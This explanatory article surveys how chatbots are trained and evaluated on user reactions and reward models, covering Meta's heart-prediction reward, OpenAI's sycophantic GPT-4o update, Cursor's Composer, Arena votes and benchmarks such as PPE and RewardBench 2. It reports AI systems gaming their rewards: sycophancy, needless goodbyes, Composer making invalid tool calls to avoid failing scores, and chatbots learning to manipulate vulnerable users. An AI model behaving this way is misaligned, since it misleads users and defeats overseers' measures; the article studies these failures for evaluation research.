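Meta can therefore estimate before release whether a new version will get more hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] to block versions predicted to get fewer, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on P[Love], so the test doesn't show how accurate the predictions remain once a chatbot is optimised for P[Love].

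### Training a chatbot to get hearts

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), as scored by reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The weight on P[Love] was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

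| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. At these rates, a million prompts would yield roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The aggressive version's 28% increase is too large to be chance. The moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one user can give many hearts.

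Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a Bradley–Terry score, where only differences count. The moderate version lost very little. Its score fell by 0.07 points, which means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time. The aggressive version lost a modest but real amount, 0.25 points, which corresponds to about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both. Han and colleagues summarize the result as a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favorable a description of the aggressive version.

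P[Love] also gives low scores to some justified refusals, as WildReward did without its refusal check. Meta's researchers tried using a small safety classifier to remove such cases from the training data, but this barely helped. They left the bias in P[Love] and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### "Sending love"

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

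The aggressive version of the chatbot started saying goodbye for no reason, with endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot wished them well and said "bye". People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart in the training data. P[Love] learned this correlation, so training the chatbot to score well on P[Love] taught it to say goodbye.

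These goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase must have come from something broader, probably the warmer tone. That makes it harder to tell improvement from reward hacking. A needless "bye" is a fault, but some users may prefer a more cheerful chatbot.

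### Do hearts measure quality?

The correlation of 0.95 shows that P[Love] predicts hearts, but it doesn't show why people give them. If a new version ends every cover letter with "You've got this!" and users like it, predicted and actual hearts will both rise and the correlation will be high, even though the letters are no better.

Han and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap. When they read replies that had received hearts, they found encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that users seemed to believe were correct. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and they concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Users usually can't tell at once whether an answer is true, so a heart given straight away can only reflect how the answer seemed.

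The argument that hearts reflect something more lasting depends on retention. The researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, allowing for how many prompts they had sent and how often they had generated images. Users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

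This is a correlation across users, and people who already like a chatbot will both give more hearts and come back more often. Training the chatbot to attract hearts may not make anyone else return. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. Ten percentage points is a large difference when the average rate is 0.1%, and the aggressive version's 28% increase added only 0.028 points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues list retention and trust as signals to explore in future.

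A more direct check is to ask some users how satisfied they were and compare their answers with what they did. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for the AI summaries that appear above search results in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*. They collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, along with users' ratings of the summaries. They point out that the same behaviour can indicate satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a web page below the summary may be looking for what the summary left out, or may have become curious about a related subject after reading it.

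### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

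OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

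*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts more of the blame on user feedback. This New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so exactly how much that reward contributed is unknown.

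Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

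The A/B test was never likely to catch the problem. If the new reward teaches a model to please people who press thumbs-up, the model will look better in an A/B test that counts thumbs-up. Measuring retention would not have helped either. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, so it needs a measure of satisfaction that doesn't rely only on how often people return.

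OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good. The rollback was only a partial fix, because it restored a version from March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

### User reactions as a secondary reward

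Some of Meta's later work gives user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by how many people used the characters and how much, but the main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. The researchers also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback.

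They decided that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model scores long answers above useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can score well by recognising the activity.
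- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest reply.

The first two biases match what happened with hearts, where the trained chatbots asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. The other two, which come from the activity and the user's earlier mood, do less harm when a model only ranks replies to the same message, because the activity and mood are the same for every reply. They matter more if a chatbot can steer the conversation towards an activity that gets more thumbs-ups. They also let a reward model predict reactions well without being good at judging replies.

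Nie and colleagues still predicted whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose replies for training. In A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Since engagement was the goal, these tests can't show whether users were better off.

The exception, version 12, shows that annotators' preferences can be over-optimised too. A reward model trained on annotated user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second, trained on internal testers' conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers also noticed a surge in emojis around this version. They now treat disagreement between the two reward models as a warning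 and aim for a win rate of about 60%.

Removing the reward for a bad habit doesn't always stop it. In another experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

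### Fast feedback on a coding model

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

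An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a heart, because the programmer has to keep working with the code. But the new version of Composer was also 10.3% faster, and speed affects people's reactions. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Some of Composer's improvement could therefore come from shorter waits.

Composer also learned to hack its reward. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The heart-trained chatbots, by contrast, asked too few questions. In both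 cases, the reward didn't depend on whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such hacks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when the model stops helping. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must improve the model. But that condition is hard to meet. Cursor discovered that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, a measure separate from the reward. Users can also notice missing code more easily than flattery, which many of them enjoy.

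### Annotators are a proxy too

One reason to use user reactions is that annotators' judgments, the usual alternative, may not match the priorities of the people who use the product, as Han and colleagues argue. Annotators also disagree with each other, which makes a reward model's progress hard to measure. In a study by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged the same pairs of replies, and a single annotator's label was too noisy to show that training had worked. When the researchers tested reward models on one annotator's label, chosen at random, training raised the accuracy of the standard type from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

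Users sometimes like replies that could weaken their own judgment, and a more carefully trained evaluator can favour such replies too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-ups than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

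Some users in the study sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when Claude produced the draft would have shown only that the draft looked good to the user then. An annotator reading the same draft wouldn't have known that the user would regret sending it either.

The stronger defence is that a reaction can be one reward among several. Meta's moderate version got more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness, and OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The weights need care, though, because a large enough gain in hearts can offset worse answers in the combined reward. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn no heart reward unless the reply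 was also helpful.

Low average harm can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users, but if a deployed chatbot did the same, its average feedback would rise only slightly, because the few manipulated users would approve of its responses.

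## How are evaluators tested against the choices of real users?

Users' choices between two replies are easier to turn into a test than reactions to a single reply, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, because a developer can give an evaluator the same two replies and count how often it picks the one the user preferred. Arena is the largest public source of such choices, and its votes make up part of the PPE benchmark. Two other benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RMB, take most of their requests from real users but get their labels from other sources.

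### Casting a vote

A visitor to Arena types any request, and two chatbots answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor then presses one of four buttons to say that the left reply is better, the right reply is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after this vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons over ratings because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading standard.

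A visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with both chatbots before voting. Each chatbot continues its own conversation, so the two contexts differ after the first turn. Suppose the left chatbot's cover letter mentions salary and the right one's doesn't. The visitor writes "no salary, please". The left chatbot corrects its letter, while the right one, with nothing to fix, makes its letter worse. The visitor may then vote for the left chatbot based only on the final letters, or for the right one based on the whole exchange. The vote doesn't show which reply decided it, so the last two replies don't form a proper preference pair.

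This affects a minority of votes. Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. Every conversation has at least one turn, so at most about 30% had more than one.

A bigger complication is that many votes have no winner. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that users declared a tie in 18.7% and judged both replies bad in 17.0%. Pairwise accuracy can only be calculated when one reply won, so developers usually leave these votes out. This makes the test easier, because a user saw a difference between the replies in every remaining pair. The test also can't show whether an evaluator recognises two equally bad replies.

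### PPE's votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from Arena data. They drew 50,000 votes so that 20 strong chatbots from 2023 and 2024 appeared equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, they kept a random sample of 16,038 votes. These come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages, though 55% of the prompts are in English.

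PPE scores an evaluator against these user votes in several ways. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the evaluator prefers the same response as the user, leaving out ties. Rank correlation compares the users' ranking of the 20 chatbots with a ranking based on the evaluator's choices. Other metrics measure whether the evaluator is confident when it should be.

An evaluator can rank chatbots much as users do and still predict individual votes poorly. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that, on the harder prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B predicted only 56.6% of votes, yet its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the users' ranking. A slight tendency to prefer the better chatbot's replies is enough to rank chatbots correctly when averaged over many votes.

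### PPE's answers that a program can check

Users sometimes vote for a persuasive wrong answer, so PPE has a second part that doesn't depend on votes. Frick and colleagues took questions on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions from five existing benchmarks. Four chatbots wrote 32 answers to each question they received, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers dropped most questions that a chatbot nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers.

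All 32 answers to a question come from the same chatbot, so an evaluator has to find the right answer among similar ones and can't succeed by favouring the chatbot that usually writes better.

For one metric, the evaluator picks the answer it rates highest out of K, and a curve plots how often that pick is correct as K grows from 1 to 32. A good evaluator's curve keeps rising. On the coding questions, many reward models' curves rose and then fell, a form of reward hacking that occurs without any training because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that exploits the evaluator's flaws.

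### Nine reward models, nine chatbots

The more important question is whether any of these scores predict how good a chatbot the evaluator will produce. To find out, Frick and colleagues trained the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with nine different reward models:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena, and had the chatbot write 16 replies to each.
2. Each reward model scored all the replies. Its favourite became the better reply of a preference pair, and a reply of random rank became the worse one.
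3. They trained a separate copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs, using DPO.
4. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama chatbots, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

The table shows three of the scores from LMArena's account. The first two cover only the harder prompts. The last column is the trained chatbot's rating from the new votes.

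| Reward model | Votes predicted | Rank correlation | Correct answers preferred | Chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
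| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

The chatbot's rating was 1178 before training, and the best copy finished 38 points higher. On this scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so a 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of decisive votes against the original. Four of the nine copies finished slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

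Accuracy on users' votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker subjects instead of its average accuracy. They think this is because a chatbot in training can exploit a weakness in any subject. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted the ratings less well, and rank correlation hardly predicted them. LMArena therefore suggests accuracy for choosing a reward model to train with, and rank correlation for choosing a judge to compare chatbots.

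The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and it is the highest of many correlations the researchers calculated. It also depends heavily on the two Athene models. In the table, the correlation between votes predicted and the chatbot's rating is about 0.71 with all nine reward models and 0.28 without those two. The Athene models are closely related, so they shouldn't count as two independent cases. Several of PPE's creators also helped to build Athene, though there is no sign that this influenced the votes.

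Arena users supplied the votes for both the test and the outcome. If they like long or neatly formatted replies, a reward model that scores such replies highly will do well on PPE and will also train a chatbot that they like. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with vote accuracy fell slightly, while the correlations for checkable answers didn't change.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. This doesn't show that high scores are harmful, because the researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also describes the benchmark as nearly saturated.

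### RewardBench 2: new prompts, no votes

Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 came from previously unpublished WildChat conversations. Malik and colleagues also checked these prompts against twenty common chatbot tests and found no overlap. This matters because a reward model may have been trained on published prompts, and a reward model benchmark that shares prompts with a chatbot benchmark will appear to predict results on the chatbot benchmark.

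The 1,865 prompts cover six areas, each with its own way of deciding which reply is right. For factual questions, two LLMs have to agree on whether a reply is accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks the reply. In five areas, each prompt comes with four replies, one of which is good. The sixth covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well here if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't score one right answer much higher than another. Arena's tie votes could test something similar, but PPE's accuracy score leaves them out.

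The benchmark can penalise an evaluator for preferring an appealing but false response. But because users didn't help decide these labels, it can't show whether the evaluator would choose the same cover letter as the applicant.

Malik and colleagues checked in two ways whether RewardBench 2 scores predict anything useful. First, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies from a small chatbot, on seven tests that mostly have checkable answers. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. Second, they used 17 reward models to train the chatbot with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Where the reward model suited the chatbot, every one that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to around 60. The scores could be used to identify poor reward models,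 but not to tell decent ones from good ones.

These correlations are with different outcomes, so they can't be ranked against each other. PPE's 0.77 is with what Arena users liked after DPO training, while the 0.87 is mostly with the correctness of answers, without any training. The 0.95 for Meta's P[Love] is with how many hearts whole versions of a chatbot would get.

### Choosing the best of several replies

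In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N replies to one request and an evaluator picks which to use. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well evaluators do this, separately from their pairwise accuracy. The researchers took about 3,200 real requests, mainly from WildChat, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4 scored the replies. From these scores, the researchers built more than 18,000 preference pairs, along with lists of one better reply and at least two worse ones. An evaluator passes a list only if it ranks the better reply above every other reply.

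One evaluator can score higher than another on pairwise accuracy but lower on best-of-N accuracy. For example, four requests might each have one good reply and three bad ones. The table shows where each evaluator ranks the good reply.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Pairs right | Lists passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
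| Evaluator B | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Evaluator A makes three mistakes, each on a different request, so it ranks the wrong reply first for three requests. Evaluator B makes four mistakes, but three are on the same request, so it ranks the wrong reply first for only two. A developer who wants to show users the top reply should choose B, even though A has better pairwise accuracy.

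Scoring by pairs and scoring by lists can also rank real evaluators differently. On RMB's helpfulness questions, Starling-RM-34B got 77.4% of pairs right and passed 60.4% of lists. Skywork-Critic-70B got fewer pairs right (75.3%) but passed more lists (64.0%).

Zhou and colleagues also had reward models pick from five replies to each prompt from other benchmarks. The list scores generally predicted the results better than the pairwise scores, and the original RewardBench predicted them poorly. The team didn't train any chatbots, so this evidence supports list scores only for best-of-N selection.

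RMB's main weakness is its labels. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4's choices matched those of human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. This difference may matter, because *Cheems* (2025), which presents a Chinese benchmark, reports that across 26 reward models its human-labelled tests predicted best-of-32 results better than versions labelled by GPT-4o.

### Scores in 2026

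Most published scores still come from small or fairly old evaluators. The first three rows below are from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The other rows combine figures from the WildReward and Skywork-Reward-V2 papers with results from Malik and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | PPE checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
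| InternLM2-7B | 53.4 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| WildReward-8B | – | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

The first three models' order on RewardBench 2 is the reverse of their order on PPE's user votes. Three models are too few to prove much, but the reversal is a reason not to treat either benchmark as a measure of general quality. Skywork's newer model leads on all three tests. It beats Starling by 33 points on RewardBench 2 but by only 8 on user votes.

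LLM judges show a similar gap. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write criteria for each request from five points of view, including a user's and a subject expert's, and then mark the replies against them. The model scored 74.5% on RewardBench 2 and 57.8% on PPE. When it wrote criteria from a single general point of view, it scored as low as 43.3% on PPE, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because two replies can meet the same criteria and the tie counts as a mistake.

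### How high could a perfect evaluator score?

Even an evaluator with the 70.6% accuracy shown in the table fails to predict almost three in ten votes. Some of these misses are due to evaluator error, and the rest to disagreement between users, which no evaluator could predict without knowing who was voting.

Arena normally records one person's vote on each pair of replies, so it can't show how often a second user would agree. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic design preferences, can measure agreement because five designers judged each pair. On average, a designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. The paper treats any model that scores above 78% as suspect, because the test data has probably leaked.

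In the nearest equivalent for chatbots, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to rejudge users' comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, or about 77% on average. Two students agreed with each other 90% of the time in one set and 79% in the other.

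A rough ceiling follows from such figures. Suppose a share p of users would choose the more popular of two replies. Two users then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible evaluator always picks the more popular reply, so it is right with probability p, where

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If a is 0.77, p is about 0.87, assuming that every pair is equally disputed. If users are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling falls to a, or 77%. The most an evaluator could reach on these comparisons is therefore between 77% and 87%, if students and voters agree about as often as two voters would.

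PPE's ceiling is probably lower, because its 20 strong chatbots are harder to tell apart. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, Wang and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of about 63%, which puts the ceiling for that data between 63% and 76%. Skywork's score suggests that PPE's ceiling is at least about 71%, unless Skywork's training data included some of the test. If PPE's ceiling were 78%, 22 of the 29 points Skywork lost would be due to disagreement among users and about 7 to its own errors. Nobody has measured the ceiling, so this split is a guess.

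Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the students to questions with no single right answer. They attribute the further gap of 5 to 10 points between students and voters mainly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the users' votes, but in 87% and 89% of the students' judgments. If an evaluator disagrees with a vote because it detected an error the voter missed, the test counts the evaluator as wrong.

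An evaluator can also match users' votes by favouring the chatbot that is better in general. Chen and colleagues found that the higher-rated chatbot won 66.7% of decisive votes between chatbots whose ratings differed by at least 20 points. A program that only looked up each chatbot's rating by name would therefore have matched about two-thirds of those votes. It would probably do worse on PPE's more closely matched chatbots, but an evaluator that recognises GPT-4's style could gain some accuracy this way without judging the reply.

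Disagreement matters less when the aim is to rank chatbots. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on 10,461 pairs of replies. The two groups often disagreed about single pairs but ranked six chatbots in the same order. However, the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change the order of ten chatbots 86% of the time.

### Who votes, and what they reward

Nobody selects Arena's voters, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that an audience of hobbyists and researchers may skew the results. A few people also have a large influence, since the most active 1% of voters in Chen and colleagues' main sample cast 22% of the votes.

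Some voters aren't trying to judge the chatbots, so Chiang and colleagues designed a check that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same chatbots. They tried it on 25 people who had sent meaningless or repetitive prompts and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the check flagged 13 of the first group and one of the ordinary users.

Length is a more serious problem for testing evaluators. LMArena included a deliberately naive evaluator that judged answers only by their length. It predicted 59.8% of votes on the harder prompts, more than Nemotron-340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the checkable answers, it scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing. An accuracy of 60% on votes therefore doesn't show that an evaluator can judge quality at all.

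To limit the influence of style, Arena's operators publish style-adjusted ratings and test evaluators on checkable answers as well as votes. The adjustment applies to the chatbots' ratings, not to PPE's 16,038 labels, so an evaluator can still score higher by preferring long replies. Developers should therefore compare their evaluator with a naive one that always picks the longer reply before they trust its score.

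Users' votes can also show whether reward models overrate certain chatbots. *CHARM* (2025) compared the average scores that five popular reward models gave chatbots with the chatbots' Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. Chatbots with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but the reward models scored some chatbots much higher than their ratings would justify.

Users' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, while the stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes stayed flat. The increase also appeared when they compared each voter's later votes with that voter's earlier ones. This supports Arena's decision to ask for comparisons, because a vote for one reply over another meant much the same in August 2024 as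 in January. The meaning of "both are bad" changed over those months, so a developer who uses those votes as pointwise labels should take the date into account.

### Leaked tests and unequal access

PPE is public, so anyone can test an evaluator on it, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility". They respond that Arena can collect new votes at any time, with newer chatbots and prompts, and that developers can add other benchmarks to the checkable part. New votes would solve the problem for a while, but researchers would have to retest every older evaluator on them before comparing scores. Papers from 2026 still report results on PPE, whose votes are on chatbots from 2023 and 2024.

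Access to Arena's data is also uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known critique of Arena, argues that this, along with private testing, favours a few large companies. It reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by 2025. The public log that Chen and colleagues used contains 1.8 million votes but none of the prompts or replies, so it can be used to rank chatbots but not to train or test an evaluator. The public collections that include the text are far smaller. Companies with chatbots on the site, however, can see the prompts that their own models receive.

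Arena's operators promised in their 2024 paper to release their data and code, and they have since released the vote log and PPE. But a company with more of the conversations than others have can still train a reward model on requests much like those in the test. A higher score would then show that the model had learned what Arena's visitors like, which may not help with people who don't use the site.

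## How accurate are judges and reward models on long conversations?

Most tests of evaluators use short conversations. Arena's averaged 1.3 turns, and RewardBench's usually have one. A high score on these tests doesn't show that an evaluator can judge a tenth reply, which may depend on something the user mentioned in the first message. Evaluators do much worse on some test sets of longer conversations, but differences in who labelled those sets and how researchers scored the evaluators seem to matter more than length.

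### Four sets of longer conversations

Ramnath and colleagues took preference pairs from existing datasets and kept those in which the user had written at least four messages. Two of their four sets come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic had split into training and test data. The third comes from WildFeedback and the fourth from Nectar, which researchers at Berkeley released in 2023 and built partly from HH-RLHF's conversations.

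| Test set | Conversations | User messages, on average | Who decided which reply was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-test | 460 | 4.7 | Paid workers |
| HH-train | 8,210 | 4.6 | Paid workers |
| Nectar | 6,531 | 4.5 | GPT-4 |
| WildFeedback | 4,684 | 6.8 | GPT-4o, guided by a user's complaint |

No user with a task of their own chose between the two replies in any of these sets. WildFeedback comes closest, since a real user objected to one reply, but GPT-4o wrote the other. Accuracy therefore means agreement with paid workers on the HH sets and largely means agreement with OpenAI's models on the other two.

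Preference datasets built with GPT models favour some judges over others. Ramnath and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge. On Nectar, it had to predict rankings made by its predecessor, GPT-4. On WildFeedback, it may have preferred the chosen replies because it had written them. The researchers thought such a bias unlikely because several models presumably wrote the replies in every dataset, but GPT-4o alone wrote the chosen replies in WildFeedback's main version. They also removed Nectar pairs whose ranking contradicted the human labels in HH-train, which excluded some cases where GPT-4 and people disagreed.

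### Dialogue acts, maxims and juries

Ramnath and colleagues suspected that the usual judge prompt isn't enough for long conversations in which the user keeps doing different things, so they wrote two prompts based on ideas from linguistics.

The first prompt uses dialogue acts, which describe what a message does, such as asking a question, making a request, thanking someone or correcting them. One message can contain several. In the researchers' example, a user who wants to moor a sailboat writes, "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" Here the user approves of the last reply, thanks the chatbot and asks a question. GPT-4o labels the dialogue acts in every message and in the two candidate replies, then picks one of the replies.

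The second prompt uses the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975, which say that a cooperative speaker is truthful, gives enough information but no more than necessary, stays relevant and speaks clearly. Some of the prompt's twelve rules come from Grice, and later researchers added the others for chatbots, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge. GPT-4o decides which reply follows each rule better, with "both" and "neither" as options, and then gives an overall verdict.

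The researchers also combined prompts into what they call juries. They ran the dialogue-act prompt twice, swapping the order of the replies. If both runs favored the same reply, that was the jury's verdict. If not, they ran the maxims prompt the same way, and if those results also conflicted, they used an ordinary prompt that asked for a verdict and an explanation. In another version, a reward model decided the cases that the first two prompts had left unresolved.

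| Accuracy (%) | HH-test | HH-train | Nectar | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 55.7 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 59.8 | 60.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
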